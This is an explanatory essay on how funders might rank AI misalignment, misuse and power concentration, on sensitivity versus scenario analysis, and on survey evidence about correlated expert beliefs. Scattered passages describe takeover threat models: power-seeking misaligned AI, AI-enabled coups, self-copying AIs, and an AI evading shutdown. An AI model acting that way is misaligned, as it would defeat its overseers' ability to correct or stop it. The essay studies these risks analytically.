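# Testing AI risk priorities: one assumption at a time or whole worldviews

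## What are the assumptions, and what are the two ways of testing them?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause great harm in several ways, and people working to prevent that harm have to decide which deserves most of their effort. The three dangers raised most often are AI systems that depart from their developers' intentions, people who use AI as a weapon, and small groups who use AI to take power. Any ranking of the three rests on assumptions about how the technology will develop and how governments will react, and informed people disagree about nearly all of these assumptions. An analyst can test how much a ranking depends on them by changing one at a time, or by changing them all together to move from one whole worldview to another. The two tests may give different results.

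A lot of money depends on the ranking. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, reports $351 million for AI safety and security work in 2025 and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. It also reports more than $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026. It still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, and is limited more by staff time than by money. A government deciding where to place a few dozen specialists faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

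Organisations already prioritise different AI risks. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and sets apart a large class of "structural" risks because each tends to need its own remedy. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives its top ranking to loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power. The charity's site menu lists catastrophic AI misuse only among the "emerging priorities", though engineered pandemics have their own place among the core problems. Some of this difference comes from what each organisation can do, since a company's engineers can audit a model more easily than they can reform a constitution, and some presumably comes from what each expects to happen.

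### The three dangers

Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, in the extreme case to the point where humans lose control of them. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them and to stop humans from interfering. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend this argument against several objections. They call it credible but do not claim it is established.

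Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. Developers have already changed their behaviour in response to this risk. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

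Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could happen. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace those people with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

The border between misuse and power concentration is partly a matter of convention. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reasonably classify a group's use of an obedient AI to subjugate everyone else as misuse. Separate names are useful because the remedies can conflict. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* concedes that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities. But Forethought considers exclusive access one of the main risk factors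 for a coup, and wants developers to share their best systems with several independent parties.

Comparing the three is fairly recent. 80,000 Hours began ranking "risks from artificial intelligence" as a single problem in 2016, and its profile dealt mainly with misaligned, power-seeking systems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that more issues came into view as AI advanced. The kind of evidence also differs between risks. Bengio and colleagues describe robust empirical evidence for some, such as AI-generated media and cybersecurity, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise finds misuse already more pronounced in real incidents than most other risks. An analyst who counts incidents will therefore rank misuse high almost automatically,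 because a danger that arrives only with more capable systems produces few incidents beforehand. Looking beyond incidents means getting numbers from elsewhere, which requires assumptions.

### The four assumptions

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls such assumptions "strategic parameters", meaning features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses and which remedies suit it. These parameters are often the cruxes of people's disagreements, the questions whose answers would change someone's view of the overall risk. Four matter most for ranking the three dangers.

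**Alignment difficulty** is how much work and luck it takes to make very capable AI do what its developers intend. The harder alignment is, the greater the danger of misalignment. Easy alignment still leaves the danger of misuse, because an AI that reliably does what it is told will also do so for a would-be dictator or a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. Hard alignment does not rule out a coup. Obvious misalignment would deter a plotter, but Forethought points out that a plotter might rely on AI that only seems loyal, and succeed for a while before the AI takes over in turn.

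**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff raises the danger of misalignment, because it leaves little time to find and fix mistakes. It also raises the danger of power concentration, because a developer could turn a small lead into an enormous one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains how software alone might cause a fast takeoff. Developers can use improved AI systems for AI research almost immediately, whereas they usually have to wait years for factories to produce better hardware. AI could then make years of progress in months or less.

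Authors define "takeoff" differently, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the calendar time between human-level and superintelligent AI, so "fast" means minutes to days and "slow" means decades or longer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The two measures can give different results if the big gains happen inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them. The definition here, like Bostrom's, is based on capability.

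**State competence** is how well governments notice, understand and respond to dangers from AI. More of it should reduce misuse, since police, public health agencies and regulators do much of the containing. It should also help against misalignment if governments can make developers test their systems properly. Its effect on power concentration is unclear. Forethought asks governments to oversee AI developers more closely and to build technical expertise in the executive and the legislature, but it also names heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says that more government oversight may make a power grab by a company harder and one by officials easier. A state can be good at acting without being good at restraining its own leaders, so an analyst who enters state competence as one number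 with one direction of effect is implicitly assuming that the two go together.

**Misuse potential** is how much harm a malicious person or group could do with available AI. It raises the danger of misuse more or less by definition. Much depends on availability, because a model's knowledge matters less if its safeguards hold, and more if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), which nobody can recall afterwards. Greater misuse potential also strengthens the case for keeping the best AI in few hands, which power concentration requires.

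### Changing one assumption at a time

One-at-a-time analysis, also called one-way sensitivity analysis, is the standard way to find out which assumptions a result depends on. Suppose a funder has a model that takes values for the four assumptions and estimates, for each of the three dangers, how much harm an extra grant to address it would avert.

The funder first chooses a baseline, which is a central value for each assumption, and then gives each assumption a low and a high value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, recommends starting in much the same way for uncertain costs and benefits, with a most likely value and the lowest and highest reasonable values. The funder then sets alignment difficulty to its low value, leaves the other three assumptions at baseline, runs the model and records the result. It runs the model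 again with alignment difficulty at its high value, returns that assumption to baseline, and does the same for takeoff speed. Testing all four assumptions takes nine runs, including the baseline.

Analysts usually draw the results as a bar chart. Each assumption gets a horizontal bar that runs from the result at one extreme to the result at the other, around the baseline result. The bars are sorted from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, so the chart tapers like a funnel. This shape gives the chart its name in YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a British health economics consultancy. A funder needs to know both how long each bar is and whether it crosses the point where misuse overtakes misalignment as the top priority. A short bar may cross that point even if a longer one does not.

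People like this method because, if only one assumption changed between two runs, that assumption must have made the difference. Oracle's *Measuring Variable Effects with the Tornado Analysis Tool*, the manual for a commercial forecasting program, says that freezing the other variables at their base values removes their effects. Each further assumption adds only two runs, and a minister can read the chart without knowing any statistics. The method also suggests where more research might help. Health economists use it constantly. Taylor and Davis, in *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story*, describe the diagram as a common way of reporting uncertainty about whether a treatment is worth its cost, though, as their title suggests, they are critical of it. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) describes the method as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the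 modelling literature generally, but argues against it.

Another attraction, which analysts mention less often, is that nobody has to decide how the assumptions relate to each other. YHEC's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016) notes the drawback that the method ignores correlations, the tendency of two quantities to be high or low together. When the funder changes takeoff speed to "very fast", state competence stays the same. The funder is then making an unwritten assumption, which may be correct, that governments would cope as well with a few weeks' notice as with ten years'.

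### Changing the whole bundle

A worldview bundle is a set of values, one for each assumption, that a person could coherently hold together. In bundle analysis, the funder sets every assumption to its value in one bundle, runs the model and notes the ranking of the three dangers. The funder then does the same with the next bundle and compares the rankings.

To take two invented examples, one bundle might combine hard alignment, a fast takeoff and governments that understand too late, with moderate misuse potential. Another might combine tractable alignment, a takeoff over many years and fairly capable governments with high misuse potential, because powerful models spread widely before anyone restricts them. A funder who compares the two learns how the ranking would look to two people who disagree about nearly everything. A tornado diagram cannot show this, because each of its runs changes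 only one assumption from the baseline.

A scenario here is a description of a future built on one such bundle. Governments already use a similar method. In the Green Book, scenario analysis means judging a proposal's value for money under each of a range of plausible future outcomes. With scenarios, it is harder to tell which assumption caused a change in the result. If misalignment ranks first under one bundle and misuse under the other, the comparison alone can't show which of the four assumptions that changed was responsible. The method also depends heavily on which values the analyst thinks belong together, and values can belong together in more than one way.

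### Three senses of "travelling together"

Someone who says that believing alignment is hard goes with believing takeoff will be fast could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

They may mean that the beliefs are correlated **across people**, so that researchers who give a high answer to one question also tend to give a high answer to the other. This is a fact about the researchers, and it may have a social explanation. *Advanced AI Governance* warns of "deference cycles" in debates about when advanced AI will arrive, in which a few people's opinions tacitly inform many others and everyone seems to have reached the same conclusion independently. If the same few people also have views on alignment and on governments, whole bundles of beliefs could spread this way.

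The claim may instead be about correlation **within one person's uncertainty**. For example, a forecaster who is unsure about both takeoff speed and misuse potential might raise their estimate of misuse potential on learning that takeoff was going to be fast. Neither has to cause the other. The forecaster may think that both depend on how good AI becomes at scientific research, so evidence about one is indirectly evidence about the other. Describing this uncertainty requires a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, because a separate probability for each assumption leaves out how they are related. Someone who gives even odds to hard alignment and even odds to fast takeoff might expect both or neither, or might expect exactly one of the two, and the separate odds would be the same in either case.

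Finally, two assumptions may be linked **by cause in the world**. Takeoff speed and state competence are the clearest example. According to Sarma and colleagues, people would have years to observe progress, develop safety measures and adapt governance under a gradual takeoff, while a rapid one might move too fast for governments to follow. The speed itself would make the response worse, whatever anyone believed about it. Causation could also run the other way if a competent government decided to slow development.

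Beliefs can be correlated in one of these senses without being correlated in the others. If two camps were each certain of their own set of beliefs, those beliefs would be perfectly correlated across people, but no one in either camp would have any uncertainty in which they could be correlated. To work out what to expect, a funder needs a joint probability distribution that reflects its own uncertainty, and other people's opinions are at most evidence about what that distribution should be. What a grant would change depends on what causes what, so paying for better-informed regulators will not make alignment any easier, even if everyone who trusts regulators also thinks that alignment is easy.

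## Do beliefs about AI risk travel together?

Asking the same people about alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, state competence and misuse potential would show directly which answers go together, but nobody appears to have done this for all four. Most surveys ask how dangerous AI is overall and when it will reach human level. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. That gap could come from one disputed assumption, or from several smaller disagreements that all widen it.

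### Two clusters among 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct search for clusters of belief. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

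Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, from which a language model extracted the most common objections and counterarguments. Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The mean ratings were:

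| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
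| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ far more on whether people could simply switch such a system off. Industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

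Field then calculated the correlation between each pair of answers. Correlations range from −1 (one answer always falls as the other rises) to 1 (the two rise together perfectly), with 0 meaning no such relationship. Field drew the results as a network, linking two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 in either direction.

Two clusters of beliefs stood out. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

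Field calls the beliefs within each cluster strongly correlated, but the coefficients in the paper's appendix are modest. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about has a correlation of 0.33 with thinking the risks are overstated, 0.23 with thinking we can always turn AIs off, 0.22 with seeing AIs as tools, and −0.31 with thinking that existing methods can produce AGI. The signs are as expected, but a correlation of 0.33 means that one answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. If the answers followed a bell curve, someone above the median on one question would be above the median on the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

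The links inside the two clusters may be stronger, but the appendix gives exact figures for only two of the nine statements, and neither belongs to a cluster. The second is about the welfare of AIs. Field describes this belief as correlating minimally with the others, yet its correlation with expecting self-preservation drives is also 0.33, as high as any in the appendix.

Some of the clustering comes from the wording. "Catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" are nearly opposites, so careful readers will tend to agree with one and reject the other. Their consistency on this single question is little evidence of whether separate beliefs go together.

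The survey also included only ten safety researchers, and probably only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their mean ratings are multiples of one seventh. Most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Their answers differed enough from everyone else's to affect the correlations for the whole sample. A rough calculation from the published means suggests that this difference accounts for about a third of the 0.33 correlation between "too far away" and "overstated".

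The response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people who already had strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings and then asked for the ratings again. Opinions barely changed, which Field takes as support for robust worldviews. This support is weak, because a reading of under five minutes might not change even an isolated opinion.

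The larger problem for a funder is that none of the survey's nine statements is about takeoff speed, state competence or misuse potential. Three of them, about tools, off switches and self-preservation, bear at least indirectly on alignment difficulty. The survey's question about timelines asked when people *want* AGI rather than when they expect it.

### When AGI arrives and how dangerous it is

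The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* does include expected dates. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and their probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. The organisers call this weak and noisy. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

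AGI timelines had a clearer connection with what people wanted to fund. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. So two people could give similar estimates of total risk but disagree about priorities because of their timelines. Support for work on power concentration, meaning AI-enabled takeover by humans, was much broader, with 73% wanting more resources for it.

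The respondents did not represent the full range of opinion. In the comments on the results, one critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had promoted memos about human takeover beforehand. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The answers also covered a narrow range, with half of the AGI dates falling between 2031 and 2036. By contrast, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, even though the definition excluded physical work. Correlations usually look weaker when answers vary less.

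A much larger survey suggests that sorting people into optimists and pessimists leaves out part of what they believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Many who gave high probabilities to very bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to very good ones. Among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48.4% still put at least 5% on something as bad as human extinction. Among those who leaned the other way, 58.6% put at least 5% on extremely good outcomes. One plausible reading is that people differ on how much AI will matter as well as on whether it will go well. If so, a single scale from "tool" to "agent" is too simple to describe their views.

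*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. A funder who samples worldviews by picking one confident person from each camp will therefore miss about half of the variation. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so any camps that exist are not divided by profession.

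The panel's forecasts also provide evidence about how one person's uncertainties are correlated. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast the same harms twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Expected 2031 losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

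Experts were also more worried about democracy if AI progressed rapidly. In that case, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about speed, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. These experts therefore thought faster AI would make several dangers worse at once. Every panellist answered for both scenarios, so the results don't show that people who *expect* rapid progress worry most.

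### The six pairs

None of these surveys gives a correlation across people for any pair of the four assumptions. A few come close, because the same respondents answered related questions.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners about AGI timelines, loss of control and the government's ability to test AI systems. A majority thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they found acceptable, and respondents agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity for testing. Such agreement makes correlations between beliefs hard to find, because a belief that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why people differ on something else.

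For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce harm. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five most severe risks, as was the centralisation of power. The published figures are averages, so they don't show whether the same experts feared both or half feared weapons and the other half feared centralised power.

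Takeoff speed has had the least attention. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI authors, asked about an "intelligence explosion" driven by automated research, but each participant saw only one of three versions of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closest to covering the topic, with a set of questions about AI that improves AI, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

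| Pair | Correlation across people | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed | Not measured | 0.23 between "AGI is too far away" and "we can always turn off AIs" (Field); −0.25 between AGI date and existential risk (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) |
| Alignment difficulty and state competence | Not measured | Separate results on loss of control and government testing (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
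| Alignment difficulty and misuse potential | Not measured | Average severity ratings for 24 separate risks (MIT) |
| Takeoff speed and state competence | Not measured | Separate forecasts on AI-driven research (Forecasting Research Institute) and on governments restricting a model's release (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Takeoff speed and misuse potential | Not measured | Cybercrime losses about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow (Forecasting Research Institute) |
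| State competence and misuse potential | Not measured | Chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks stays above 10% even with pragmatic mitigation (MIT) |

Both coefficients in the first row rely on proxies for the two beliefs being compared. They use the date of AGI in place of the speed of takeoff, though someone could expect AGI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual improvement, or AGI in 2060 followed by superintelligence within a month. They also use existential risk in place of alignment difficulty, which is only one of many things that affect that risk. Still, two very different samples both gave a correlation of about 0.25 in the expected direction, which mildly supports the idea that these beliefs come in bundles.

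An analyst who treats the blanks as zeros assumes that the beliefs are unrelated. The evidence supports that assumption no better than it supports a strong connection.

Some of the missing figures could be worked out from existing survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute can match its panellists across surveys, and did so for 264 people who answered both the first and the eighth. It could check whether those who expect AI to accelerate AI research also doubt that governments will step in. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of its 2023 survey in December 2024, along with the code, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare answers about an intelligence explosion with answers about risk. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote in October 2025 that the results of the group's 2024 survey were "coming soon".

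### People who do not fit

Interviews can show combinations of beliefs that a correlation hides. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so most would probably have landed in the same cluster in a survey like Field's.

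They still disagreed about a lot. Four thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning a jump to superintelligence within months, days or even hours, and one thought it unlikely. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. These counts are minimums, because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. They also don't show whether the same people expected a hard takeoff and feared misalignment.

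David Krueger's views come closest to one of the bundles of beliefs a funder might invent, because they combine fast takeoff, weak institutions and loss of control. Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month, and saw humanity's failure to coordinate as the underlying problem.

Nora Belrose, by contrast, combined low concern about misalignment and misuse with higher concern about concentrated power. Belrose put the probability of an AI takeover at about 1% and that of extreme inequality becoming permanent at about 5%. Belrose favoured open-source AI as the remedy, arguing that it spreads power more widely. Belrose accepted that this would increase misuse but did not think the risk of terrorism was big enough to outweigh the benefit. If a funder considered only a "hard alignment" bundle and a "widespread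 misuse" bundle, neither would fit this view.

Alex Turner also rejected the usual misalignment story, arguing that language models are good at working out what people mean. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for one, and gave the example of North Korea getting hold of a very sophisticated system. On this view, alignment is fairly easy and the danger comes from the people giving instructions. Turner would have preferred slower progress but opposed a pause, so even support for slowing down is not a reliable guide to someone's other beliefs.

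Fear of misalignment does not require belief in a fast takeoff either. Adam Gleave argued that an AI no smarter than Gleave could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply, and that many such copies might take over "even without superintelligence". Daniel Filan described a slower route, in which AIs gradually come to run an economy that hardly needs people, until humans end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Neither account includes its author's forecast of takeoff speed, but each shows how someone could consistently expect both slow takeoff and hard alignment. No survey has counted how many people hold both views.

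The opposite combination, fast progress with low risk, is easier to find. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity this century. The same panel expected rapid progress to bring large benefits, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. People may disagree about whether 10% is low, but it is far from the view that fast AI almost certainly means disaster.

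## Why do these beliefs travel together, and do they change together?

A funder who wants to use the correlations between beliefs about AI risk, such as those behind Field's two clusters, needs to know what produced them. If a fast takeoff would weaken governments' response, a risk model has to include that effect. If people who expect a fast takeoff distrust governments only because their friends do, the model should leave out the correlation. Both beliefs may also follow from a more general one, such as an opinion about how quickly the world changes.

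### Causes in the world

The most obvious causal link is time. Developers correct AI systems largely by trial and error. They run a system, notice a failure, work out a fix and train a new version. A takeoff lasting ten years would allow many rounds of this before the systems became too capable to correct safely, while one lasting ten weeks might allow one or two. Governments would also need time to notice a danger, agree that it is real, pass a law and hire people to enforce it, and few could do all of that in ten weeks.

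Takeoff speed affects a model in two different places. Speed makes the government response worse, so an analyst who raises takeoff speed should also lower state competence. A fast takeoff need not make alignment harder, but it leaves less time for the work. That does little harm if developers can get alignment right at the first attempt, but it could be disastrous if they need twenty rounds of correction. This interaction between speed and difficulty would exist even if the two were uncorrelated.

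Fast progress might also improve the response, because alarming events get people's attention. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes forecasters on both sides, under aliases. "James" thought that if testers found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, people would probably step up work on alignment and safeguards. "Zoe" thought that if everyone expected human-level AI to bring huge economic gains, countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety, because the best models would be a strategic advantage. An analyst who links the speed of progress to the response has to decide which effect is stronger.

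### A shared background belief

James and Zoe took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrived, it often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

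Either starting point could produce a whole set of beliefs about AI. If the world changes slowly, takeoff will probably be gradual, governments will have time to learn, developers will find most faults before they matter, and dangerous tools will spread slowly enough for defences to keep up. Someone who stopped assuming slow change would have reason to revise all four beliefs.

The forecasts fit this explanation fairly well. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected long delays while companies adopted the technology, robots caught up with software, and people kept doing the last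 few difficult tasks. The groups gave similar chances of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later.

Another background difference was that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a general difference in worldview. The reader pointed out that if the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it likes. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because history can't supply the evidence. If so,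 the concerned group relies on theory because it expects AI to be dangerous, and this reliance can't explain why it expects that.

A funder's analysis should include background beliefs because they link the funder's uncertainties about different questions. If a funder is unsure whether the world usually changes slowly, evidence about takeoff speed should also shift their view of state competence, and vice versa. But this link is only as reliable as the generalisation behind it, and "the world usually changes slowly" may be a good guide to legislatures but a poor one to software.

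### Trusting the same people

People may also hold a set of beliefs because the people they trust hold it. In *What Are the Chances You’re Right About Everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued that anyone who holds a package of unrelated opinions should be less confident in it. His examples come from American politics. A person's view of gun control does not commit them to any view of illegal immigration, yet among 406 people in an online survey the two had a correlation of −0.385. Views on the minimum wage and on whether the police treat African Americans unfairly had a correlation of 0.441. Both correlations are stronger than any between AI beliefs in Field's appendix, where the largest were 0.33.

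Joshi then argues that a committed partisan has to believe the other side is "anti-reliable", meaning it consistently arrives at the false answer. If one party is right about nine unrelated yes-or-no questions on which the two disagree, the other is wrong about all nine. Ignorance would not explain that, since people who guess get about half of such questions right. Nor does the pattern look like a difference in expertise. On a difficult physics test, physicists' answers cluster around the truth and everyone else's scatter. Joshi thinks the most likely explanation for two opposing clusters is that neither side has a monopoly on truth and both acquired their packages of beliefs through something other than good evidence.

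The argument has an exception when one core error explains all the others. An engineer who thinks the Moon's gravity is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is really 1.62, will get a whole series of landing calculations wrong. Similarly, Joshi's special problem disappears if a single principle lies behind all of a party's positions. But if the positions rest on five separate principles, the partisan has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

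Beliefs about AI fall partly under this exception. Takeoff speed and state competence are causally linked, and a general belief about the pace of change could connect several assumptions. Joshi's challenge is harder to avoid for alignment difficulty and state competence. How readily a neural network learns the right goals has little to do with how well a government is run, so someone who is sure about both because their colleagues are should be less sure. Joshi advises people to lower their confidence or seek out evidence that their own side tends not to read. Changing a few opinions at random would be no more rational than keeping them all.

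Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* that belonging to a cluster can be evidence that one's beliefs are true. Suppose that many people think independently and that each has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. On ten unrelated questions, only about 0.6% of them will get everything right, but no other set of answers will be as common. In a large population, these people form a visible cluster around the truth. Other clusters form around opinion leaders whose followers copy all their answers. If there is one cluster of each kind and no way to tell them apart, someone at the centre of either has about a 50% chance of being right on all ten questions.

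This is less reassuring for a funder than it sounds, because in the same model, confidence in each answer the clusters disagree on should fall from 60% to about 50% unless there is other evidence. Joshi and Hedden therefore agree that someone without such evidence should be less sure of the disputed beliefs. Hedden's model also requires many independent thinkers. With four yes-or-no questions and 60% accuracy, about 13% would get all four right, and about 9% would give each of the four sets of answers with one mistake. A survey of a few dozen AI researchers could easily miss the difference, particularly if many of the researchers had learned the subject from the same few writers.

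Packages of beliefs can form without anyone being irrational, as Dellsén describes in *Interthematic Polarization*. If you think someone is wrong about climate change, you have some reason to think that their reasoning is poor or their sources are misleading. Either could also affect their beliefs about vaccines, so you should trust them a little less on vaccines and trust people who agree with you about the climate a little more. If everyone does this, opinions on the two topics become correlated even though neither is evidence about the other. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly explains trust in one's own side as an inference that its members are more likely to be right.

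Even if everyone involved is reasonable, the resulting correlation reflects whom people trust, so a funder should not treat it as a link between assumptions in a risk model. The funder should also count fifty people who took their views from one researcher as far fewer than fifty independent opinions.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study with the 22 participants, two camps tried to find out why they disagreed. After a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, critics had suggested that the two sides did not engage enough with each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

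The study had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and each had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks.

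By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, so it excluded futures in which people survive under the control of AI or a dictator.

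Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the probability of catastrophe if the event did *not* happen from those two answers and the participant's overall forecast. Some of the median forecasts were:

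| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
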